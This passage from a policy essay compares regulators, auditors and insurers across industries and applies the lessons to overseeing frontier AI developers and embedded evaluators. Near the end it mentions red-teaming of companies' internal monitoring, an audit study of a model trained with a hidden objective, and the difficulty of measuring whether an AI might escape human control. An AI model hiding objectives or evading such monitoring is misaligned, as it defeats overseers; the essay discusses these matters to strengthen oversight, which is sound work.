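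Carrigan doubts that the combined mandate was the main cause of the oil spill. A 2008 report by the department's inspector general found that MMS employees had accepted gifts from energy firms and had sex with the firms' staff, according to the Associated Press (2026). But Carrigan found that most of this happened in the revenue unit, according to The Regulatory Review. That unit was run from Colorado, far from the offices that regulated drilling in the Gulf, and the units were already so separate that they struggled to share production data. Carrigan puts more of the blame on Congress, presidents and the public, who all wanted more drilling and would have put the same pressure on a new regulator.

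After the spill, the government required stronger equipment for controlling wells, formal safety management by companies, and checks by independent engineers. MMS could have issued the same rules if its leaders had wanted to. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight and was still investigating accidents under policies from before the disaster.

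No American well has since caused a comparable spill, but such spills are rare. If one happened every 40 years on average, there would be a 68 percent chance of going 15 years without one, even if nothing had improved.

In July 2026 the Interior Department recombined the leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration. The department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that the two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems, and that reviews of the disaster had blamed the companies' failures more than MMS's structure. It keeps the safety rules and leaves revenue collection in its separate office. It also says the merger will support the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

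A better regulator might have prevented the blowout, even though the department is right that the companies caused it. Official reviews after the spill had called for separating safety enforcement from lease sales, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. The order recombines those two jobs. Only revenue collection stays separate, and Carrigan thought it had done little to weaken safety.

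*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that critics said the merger reversed key reforms. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* reports that Democratic lawmakers asked the GAO to investigate, and that the administration was also proposing to cut the two bureaus' staff by 20 percent. If safety gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the cuts caused it. The new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, soon left for the oilfield services firm Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*), which had cemented the BP well.

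### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner, Tepco.

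Tepco had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the plant, but it did not give the regulator this figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. Even an independent regulator could not have acted on a calculation it had not seen, though it might have demanded such calculations sooner. The book version of *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) challenges the view that the agency's conflicting missions explain its failure.

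The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the old agency in September 2012. The next year it set tougher standards and applied them to existing reactors. In 2020 a reactor at Sendai had to shut down because its owner had missed a deadline for building defences against terrorism. In 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. This was the first such refusal under the new rules. These decisions are good evidence that o fell, since the old agency had rarely imposed such costs on a power company.

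The evidence that Japan became safer overall is weaker. Of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the Fukushima disaster, only 14 had restarted by the end of 2025, and idle reactors have few accidents. Power companies burned more imported fuel, and electricity prices rose. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that about 1,280 more people died between 2011 and 2014 because they could not afford enough heating, which is more than the accident had killed. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority was responsible for only some of this, because courts, governors and public opposition also kept reactors closed.

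The economy ministry kept some influence. In 2022 it emerged that the authority's staff had privately discussed longer lifetimes for old reactors with ministry officials before the commissioners considered the subject. The authority approved the change in 2023 by four votes to one.

### Investigating air crashes

Aviation also separates the regulator from accident investigators. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator of airlines and aircraft makers. An investigator may find that the regulator approved a bad design, which is awkward if both belong to the same department.

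In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Canada, and the NTSB recommended changes to the door. The FAA accepted an informal promise from the manufacturer instead of ordering them. In March 1974 the same fault brought down a DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. Congress made the NTSB fully independent that year. The case also shows the limits of this reform, because the board had already given the right advice and only the FAA could order the changes.

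The NTSB still cannot order safety changes. In 1988 it asked for smoke detectors in certain cargo holds, but the FAA thought they would cost too much. A fire in such a hold killed 110 people on a ValuJet flight in 1996. Congress then ended the FAA's own dual mandate by removing its duty to promote aviation, and the FAA required the detectors.

Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that the worldwide risk of death from flying fell about 39-fold, from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. It is unclear how much removing the FAA's mandate to promote aviation contributed, because jets, simulators and collision warnings also improved, and the risk fell in many countries that had no similar reform. After losing that mandate, the FAA still left much of the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of those planes crashed in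 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The board's lack of power has one advantage. It licenses nothing, so it has no past approvals to defend when it explains a crash. AI has no equivalent board. The outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face could work inside OpenAI only with its permission.

### Captured, or too cautious

The Davis-Besse and 737 MAX cases show that regulatory capture can persist even when separate organizations run and oversee a dangerous activity. An industry can influence a separate regulator if it supplies the regulator's data and later hires many of the regulator's employees.

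A separate regulator may also be too cautious. Suppose a new reactor would bring the public $1 billion in benefits but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so the public gains $900 million on average. A regulator that gets no credit for the electricity but much of the blame for an accident serves its own interests best by refusing to approve the reactor. It may also gain from public alarm, which builds support for a larger inspectorate.

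Critics of the NRC make roughly this complaint. In 2012 it approved construction of new reactors for the first time in more than 30 years. For most of that period hardly anyone applied, because costs were high and demand was low, so the gap is poor evidence of excessive caution. Still, in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to consider their benefits. A separate order created a way for the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, to approve some test reactors itself, partly restoring the combination of promotion and regulation that Congress ended in 1974.

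A law or policy can limit both faults by defining how safe is safe enough. Since 1986 the NRC has had a goal that reactors should add no more than a tenth of one percent to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident. AI regulators would find such a goal much harder to apply, because nobody can yet calculate the chance that a given model will cause a disaster.

### Funders that review their own experiments

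In biology, the separation is incomplete. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for the experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets, and it also helps decide which proposals are dangerous enough for special review. In October 2014 the government paused funding for gain-of-function research on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a review panel in NIH's parent department.

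The panel saw only what the funders sent it, and it reviewed three projects in its first five years. Few projects may have met its narrow definition, but nobody outside could check what NIH had left out. NIH had funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. It decided that the work didn't need the panel's review as long as EcoHealth reported any virus that grew unexpectedly well. In 2023 the department's inspector general found that NIH had not monitored the grants effectively and that EcoHealth had submitted a progress report almost two years late. Neither failure shows that the research caused the pandemic, but an outside reviewer might have noticed the missing report.

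The Biden administration wrote a broader review policy, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the White House science office to replace the policy within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and paused it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years.

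The science office missed its September deadline. Meanwhile, NIH asked institutions to search their own research for projects that might qualify, and that summer it suspended dozens of studies, including work on tuberculosis. This showed that the government could stop research quickly. But the order did not create a separate overseer, because researchers had to apply a vague definition to their own work and the funder decided the doubtful cases.

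Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, which a Senate committee approved in 2024, would set up an independent board of nine members, most of them scientists and security experts from outside government. Agencies could not fund high-risk research on pathogens without the board's approval. This would greatly reduce agencies' control over the decision, although the board would still rely on applicants to describe their experiments honestly.

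The proposal has two other weaknesses. Many of the scientists best able to judge an experiment do similar work or compete for the same grants, so the board would have to choose between expertise and independence. It would also cover only federally funded research, so a company or a foreign laboratory could do the same experiment without asking the board.

### Spies and defenders

The NSA's director has also led Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, since the command began work in 2010. Supporters of this arrangement say one leader can quickly decide whether to keep spying on an enemy's network or disable it, and that Cyber Command depends on the NSA's tools and staff. President Obama's review group recommended separate leaders in 2013. Obama declined, but by the end of 2016 he supported the idea. Congress then barred a separation until defence officials certified that it would not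 make Cyber Command less effective.

Giving the NSA and Cyber Command separate leaders would do little to discourage the NSA from keeping software flaws secret, because both organisations want to exploit them. It would be more useful to move the NSA's defensive staff, who want flaws fixed, into a separate agency. President Obama's review group proposed both changes in 2013, but in 2016 the NSA merged its defensive staff with its spies. It created a Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019, but the NSA's director still oversees both defence and spying. The main outside check is the White House board that reviews whether to disclose the flaws.

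Britain put its National Cyber Security Centre, which defends against cyberattacks, inside its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The centre opened in 2016 and was placed there so that it could use GCHQ's secret intelligence and skilled staff. When GCHQ finds a software flaw, its stated default is to tell the maker, and the centre's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees these decisions. This gives the defensive side more authority than it has at the NSA, but the chief executive still reports to the head of GCHQ.

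In 2019 the centre reported BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows that could have spread from computer to computer as WannaCry did. Spies would have found such a flaw very useful, so the report is good evidence that the centre sometimes wins the argument for disclosure, though one case can't show how often it loses. France has kept its cyber defence agency outside its intelligence services since 2009. Comparing the two countries' disclosures would be a fair test of the British arrangement, but neither country publishes enough to make that possible.

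### Safety teams and trustees

An AI company's safety team has a high d, because its members can examine models that outsiders have never heard of. Its weakness is o. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far, to find ways to control AI much more capable than people. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received that computing power.

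Oversight teams inside a company can still stop a release, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also has a safety committee that can delay a release. Under October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee's chairman sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company but not on the company's own board. This gives him some distance from the people who want to sell its models.

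Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to separate those who oversee the company from those who run it. The trustees elect a majority of the company's board and may not directly hold its stock, Fortune reported in October 2026. Unlike the founders and employees, they therefore do not get richer when Anthropic's share price rises.

But the trustees don't run tests or approve releases, and they rely largely on the company for evidence. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or elect new ones, which could take longer than releasing the model. A single share held through the founders' joint company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the election of those directors. The Trust's power has no end date but can be amended. There is no public case of the trustees stopping a release, so their willingness to do so is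 untested.

### Testers in a commerce department

CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the US government tester with a dual mandate and is part of the Commerce Department. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). That month it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had been revised to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the president's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

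The centre's director resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

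ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting there may bring test results to decision-makers sooner. But the White House also wants American companies to lead in AI, and if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone ignored a warning.

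Model testing is officially voluntary. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's actions amount to a licensing system, even though an executive order in June stated that it did not create one. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the government had not published its framework by October, so the public did not know which models it covered. A company that fails a secret test under unpublished rules can lobby for an exception without the public noticing.

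### Three bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could require |
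|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but it could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, human oversight and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

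All three would give somebody outside the company the power to order a halt, which neither a safety team nor a trust can do. But none would separate that power from a department whose job is to help American business. An independent commission like the NRC would be further removed from those who promote the industry, although Trump weakened this protection when he dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025.

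The Commerce Secretary's role matters most in an emergency. Under the SAFE AI Act the Secretary could block a release, so a person responsible for promoting the industry would decide whether to halt its most valuable product. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also let the Secretary choose the head of the new regulator without a Senate vote, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department* (2026) reports that former officials have accused the current department of failing to act on evidence of chip smuggling. The allegation concerns export controls, not AI testing, but much of the new regulator's work would also be enforcing rules against the technology industry.

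The SAFE AI Act does the most to keep d high. Its evaluators would work inside the companies, much as NRC inspectors work full time at nuclear plants. Inspectors who spend years among the people they inspect can become too friendly with them, so the NRC moves its inspectors to other plants after several years. AI evaluators would need a similar rule, and perhaps a waiting period before taking a job with a company they had tested.

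The regulator would also need enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examined a plan from OpenAI, argues that required government testing is effective only if the testers can keep up with every release. It suggests that with about five leading companies, using government testers could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

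Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. The Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately, but until the evaluators arrived, the Secretary would still depend largely on developers to learn that a model was dangerous.

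## Changing who pays for checking and who picks the checker

Governments with too few inspectors often make companies hire private auditors. A company that dislikes its auditor's report can hire someone else the next year, so the auditor may detect most dangers and still give in to the company on nearly all of them. In the terms used for regulators, such an auditor has a high d but an o close to 1.

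### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to change this comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment. Since 1996 a court order had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited each factory in three seasons, measured pollutants in its water and smoke, and reported to both the factory and the regulator.

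Factories chose and paid their own auditors, though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. A factory paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors sold reports for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), so they can't have taken all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely looked at them.

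The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 240 kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers picked each auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, so an auditor who invented ten readings would have had an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked.

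In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very clean results would have. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Some audit firms (15 of 34 in the second year) worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result.

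Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for factories far above the limit.

The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together. They have some evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped separately, but it comes from comparing the two years, not from randomisation. Higher pay alone is unlikely to have worked. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more than before, but doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more, so an auditor with no fear of a re-check would have earned more by inventing the readings.

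Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. Without re-checks, a factory could bribe the auditor it was assigned. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get work, whatever the re-checks found. And an auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of sampling would still skip it. This reasoning is convincing as economics, but a trial that introduced the changes one at a time might have shown that one was unnecessary.

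### Credit ratings and drug reviews

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old auditors, because the company that sells a bond usually pays for its rating. Until the 1970s, investors paid. Moody's began charging the sellers of corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged sellers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

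Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that support the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared ratings from an agency paid by sellers with those from one paid by investors, and found a wider gap where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency, using its ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades. None of this evidence is experimental, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all three findings.

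In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new bundles of debt, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it.

American drug companies also pay for reviews of their own products, but they can't choose the reviewer. Since 1992 they have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee for each major application, whether or not the agency approves the drug. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. Approval typically took about two years before the fees began and about one year by the end of the decade.

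The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter reached a similar conclusion in a longer study in 2012. But the economist Tomas Philipson and others estimated that faster approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to unsafe drugs. The fees probably did some harm, but more good.

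Comparing such different industries is risky, but who picks the checker seems to matter more than who pays. A drug company that dislikes the FDA's decision cannot apply to another agency for approval in the United States. The industry has its influence every five years, when the law on fees expires and the FDA negotiates new terms with the companies. Through these negotiations, companies can affect how fast the agency works, but not what it decides about a particular drug.

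### Other ways to change the reward

An agency in the earlier model gains income k for each added unit of danger, and takes blame L if disaster strikes. A budget fixed in advance sets k to zero, as the flat fee did for Gujarat's auditors. But legislatures find it hard to keep a budget fixed when a danger grows, and often they shouldn't. Britain had set its AI Security Institute's budget years ahead, but raised it after the hacking incidents of 2026. If officials expect such increases, k is above zero from the start. Donors can also commit money in advance. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and an evaluator with committed funding has less reason to worry about how donors will react to its next report.

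A sunset clause ends a programme or a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so supporters have to make the case for it again. The NSA's authority to collect phone records lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal. Its authority to collect foreigners' communications also had expiry dates, but Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The different outcomes were partly justified, since the second programme had contributed to far more investigations.

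Sunset clauses give an agency more reason to exaggerate the danger as the expiry date approaches. If a programme receives $100 million a year and each renewal lasts five years, raising the chance of renewal by ten percentage points adds $50 million to its expected funding. Sunset clauses should therefore work best when somebody outside the programme reports on the danger.

A government can also pay for a verified result. From 2010, investors funded help for men leaving Peterborough prison in England after short sentences. They would be repaid only if reoffending fell by at least 7.5 percent compared with similar men from other prisons. It fell by 9 percent, and the investors earned about 3 percent a year. This is nearly the opposite of the daily fee in Mississippi, where a prison earned more by keeping a man longer. A similar scheme for teenagers at Rikers Island in New York did not reduce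 reoffending, so the city paid nothing and the programme closed.

Paying an agency to finish its own work could be expensive. The agency in the earlier example would be $25 million a year worse off after eliminating the danger it is charged with preventing, so at a discount rate of 5 percent it would need a single payment of $500 million to break even. The government would also need a reliable way to check that the danger was gone. The smallpox campaign had one, but nobody has an equivalent for the danger that people will lose control of AI.

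Forecasts can make false alarms more costly to the people who raise them. The Brier score, named after a meteorologist, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An official who believes that an attack has a 10 percent chance of happening, and says so, has an expected score of

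0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

If he says 40 percent in order to alarm legislators, his expected score is

0.1 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.4² = 0.18

so exaggerating doubles his expected penalty. Secrecy need not prevent scoring. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts in 2014, and found them accurate and slightly underconfident.

Scoring requires many forecasts, especially for rare events. Suppose an agency gives 30 unrelated attacks a 10 percent chance each, and none of them happens. If the agency's figures were right, the chance of seeing no attacks would be only about 4 percent, so we could reasonably suspect exaggeration. At 1 percent each, it would take about 300 forecasts to learn as much. Scoring can't test the forecast of an event that could happen only once, such as an AI takeover, but AI companies and their critics could both give probabilities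 for nearer events, such as whether a model will pass a given hacking test by June. Exaggeration would still go unpunished unless legislators paid attention to the scores.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can raise L by making a company pay for the harm it does to outsiders, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose a company with $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected loss is $500 million for the public but only $100 million for the company. A precaution that costs $150 million and halves the risk would save $250 million a year in expected damage but only $50 million for the company, so the company would not pay for it.

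Suppose the law requires insurance for the full $500 billion. A fair premium would be $500 million a year. If the insurer can see the precaution and halves the premium for it, the company saves $250 million, so it will spend the $150 million. But if the insurer can't see the precaution, the premium stays the same. The company then loses even its original $50 million incentive to be careful, since the insurer will pay for any disaster.

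*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance's good effect outweighs its bad one. Insurance can reduce harm most where companies would otherwise be too careless because they could not pay for the worst accidents, expected a government rescue, were racing for customers, or had overconfident founders. Trout expects it to help most with catastrophes that hurt bystanders. It adds less for faulty products and small accidents, since customers can take their business elsewhere.

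The insurer also has to make its clients behave better. It can inspect them, charge careless ones more, refuse cover, pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Trout lists cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged clients to comply only on paper and hide information. Whether insurers improve their clients' behavior depends on the kind of client, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works.

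American nuclear power is an encouraging case, because the power companies jointly own an insurer that has used ratings from the industry's own inspection body to set premiums. Insurance against hacking has been less encouraging. After the NotPetya attack, Merck's insurers refused to pay claims of about $1.4 billion, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A court sided with Merck, and Lloyd's of London then told its insurers to exclude the most damaging attacks by states. That left the public to bear the kind of loss for which insurance might have done the most good.

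Trout thinks AI companies meet many of the conditions, but that useful insurance won't appear unless the law requires it. He favours a narrow requirement that a few leading developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they jointly own. A company could not use its own insurance subsidiary to meet the requirement, because it would then be insuring itself. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund the article.

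An insurer also earns more when people are afraid, but it has to pay when the disaster comes, so its L is much higher than that of most security agencies. A single insurer would have no competitor to undercut it if it exaggerated the risk and charged too much. It would be less tempted to do so if the companies it insured owned it jointly, because any profit would go back to them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

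Outside evaluators used to test AI models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in and giving them access like an employee's. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

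Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic began with METR, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team equipment and office space. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Their terms differ, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of them.

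| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four, and must approve each person Transluce sends |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment from AI companies, but gets free use of models | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| What they see | Internal tools and data, with access like an employee's | Selected models, records and tests, with limits on talking to staff |
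| What the company can hold back | No veto on publication, but it can require some redactions | It can ask for redactions and delays, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| What evaluators can say about limits | Whether redactions affected the conclusions | Transluce and Apollo can explain how the limits affected their work |

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is one example of such access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions.

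The same work showed that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

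A published figure just under two slightly resembles the Gujarat readings just under the legal limit, but a single figure can't establish a pattern. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, and it showed METR the private version, which a Gujarat factory with something to hide probably would not have done.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes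 it another way (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). These terms give employees good reason not to warn Apollo privately.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some of its terms are good. It can't ask Apollo for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, and the safety committee of the foundation that controls OpenAI will receive an unredacted version of Transluce's findings. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.

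Goodfire is closer to a contractor, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has a much larger conflict of interest than one that hopes for another contract.

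### The auditors due by 31 December

Six companies agreed to use outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September. In December the White House gave Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until 31 December 2026 to hire them, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know exactly what standards those auditors will apply. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the Accord.

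| Gujarat reform | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI | Auditors under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the checker | No | No | No, each company hires its own |
| A common fund pays | No, but donors pay METR | No, but Transluce takes no fee | None announced |
| A second team repeats a random sample | No | No | None announced |
| Pay depends on accuracy | No | No | None announced |

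The Accord comes closest to Gujarat's old system. Both AI companies' arrangements have conflict-of-interest rules, but so did Gujarat's old system, and auditors there still invented readings.

The table compares only structures, and METR has behaved much better than Gujarat's auditors did. Its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. They later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, and they reported new vulnerabilities at both companies. METR depends on both companies for access, but not for fees.

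In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and social ties that would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. This is too harsh on METR's published work, in which METR has already corrected Anthropic. But he is right that the arrangement depends on Anthropic's continued consent, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

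Letting companies choose their evaluators can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would put the same risk at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent. If an outsider assigned one at random, the average answer would be 6 percent. A company that knew their views could pick the one who would say 2. There is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI chose their evaluators this way, since METR and Apollo are among the most worried groups in the field. But a company that hires an auditor only because the Accord requires it might pick one that gives low estimates.

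### What a trial of AI audits could measure

Researchers could randomly assign safety claims, rather than companies, to two groups. Six companies are too few to divide, but each makes many separate claims, such as that its monitoring would catch a rogue agent. The company would choose the evaluator for half the claims, as it does now. For the rest, an outside body would draw one from a list of qualified evaluators and pay a set fee from a common fund. A second team would then repeat each evaluation without knowing the first result.

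The main measure would be the share of claims that the first evaluator accepted but the second team found to be false. If the shares were 29 percent and 6 percent, as in Gujarat, about 40 claims in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the reform were half as effective, each group would need about 210 claims. The actual study would need more because claims by the same company are not independent. A third group, in which the company chose the evaluator but errors reduced the evaluator's pay, could help separate the effects that the Gujarat trial could not separate.

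Money should not be the main obstacle. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $16 million.

The risk from an AI would be much harder to measure than pollution in Gujarat, where a second team could sample the same chimney. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. A second team that used the same bad test as the first would reach the same wrong answer.

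Researchers could avoid part of this problem by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find the objective. Three succeeded, and the team that failed could talk to the model but couldn't see its weights or training data. This result suggests that the trial could vary how much access evaluators get and count how many planted faults they find. Evaluators might still miss real faults that are unlike the planted ones.

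The trial should also record whether companies fix what the evaluators find. Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because the regulator could turn off their electricity, and no American official yet has clear legal power to impose a comparable penalty on an AI company. Random assignment could also lead to leaks, since an evaluator might learn one company's secrets and start work at its rival a few months later. Researchers would need to count leaks and delayed releases as well as false claims.
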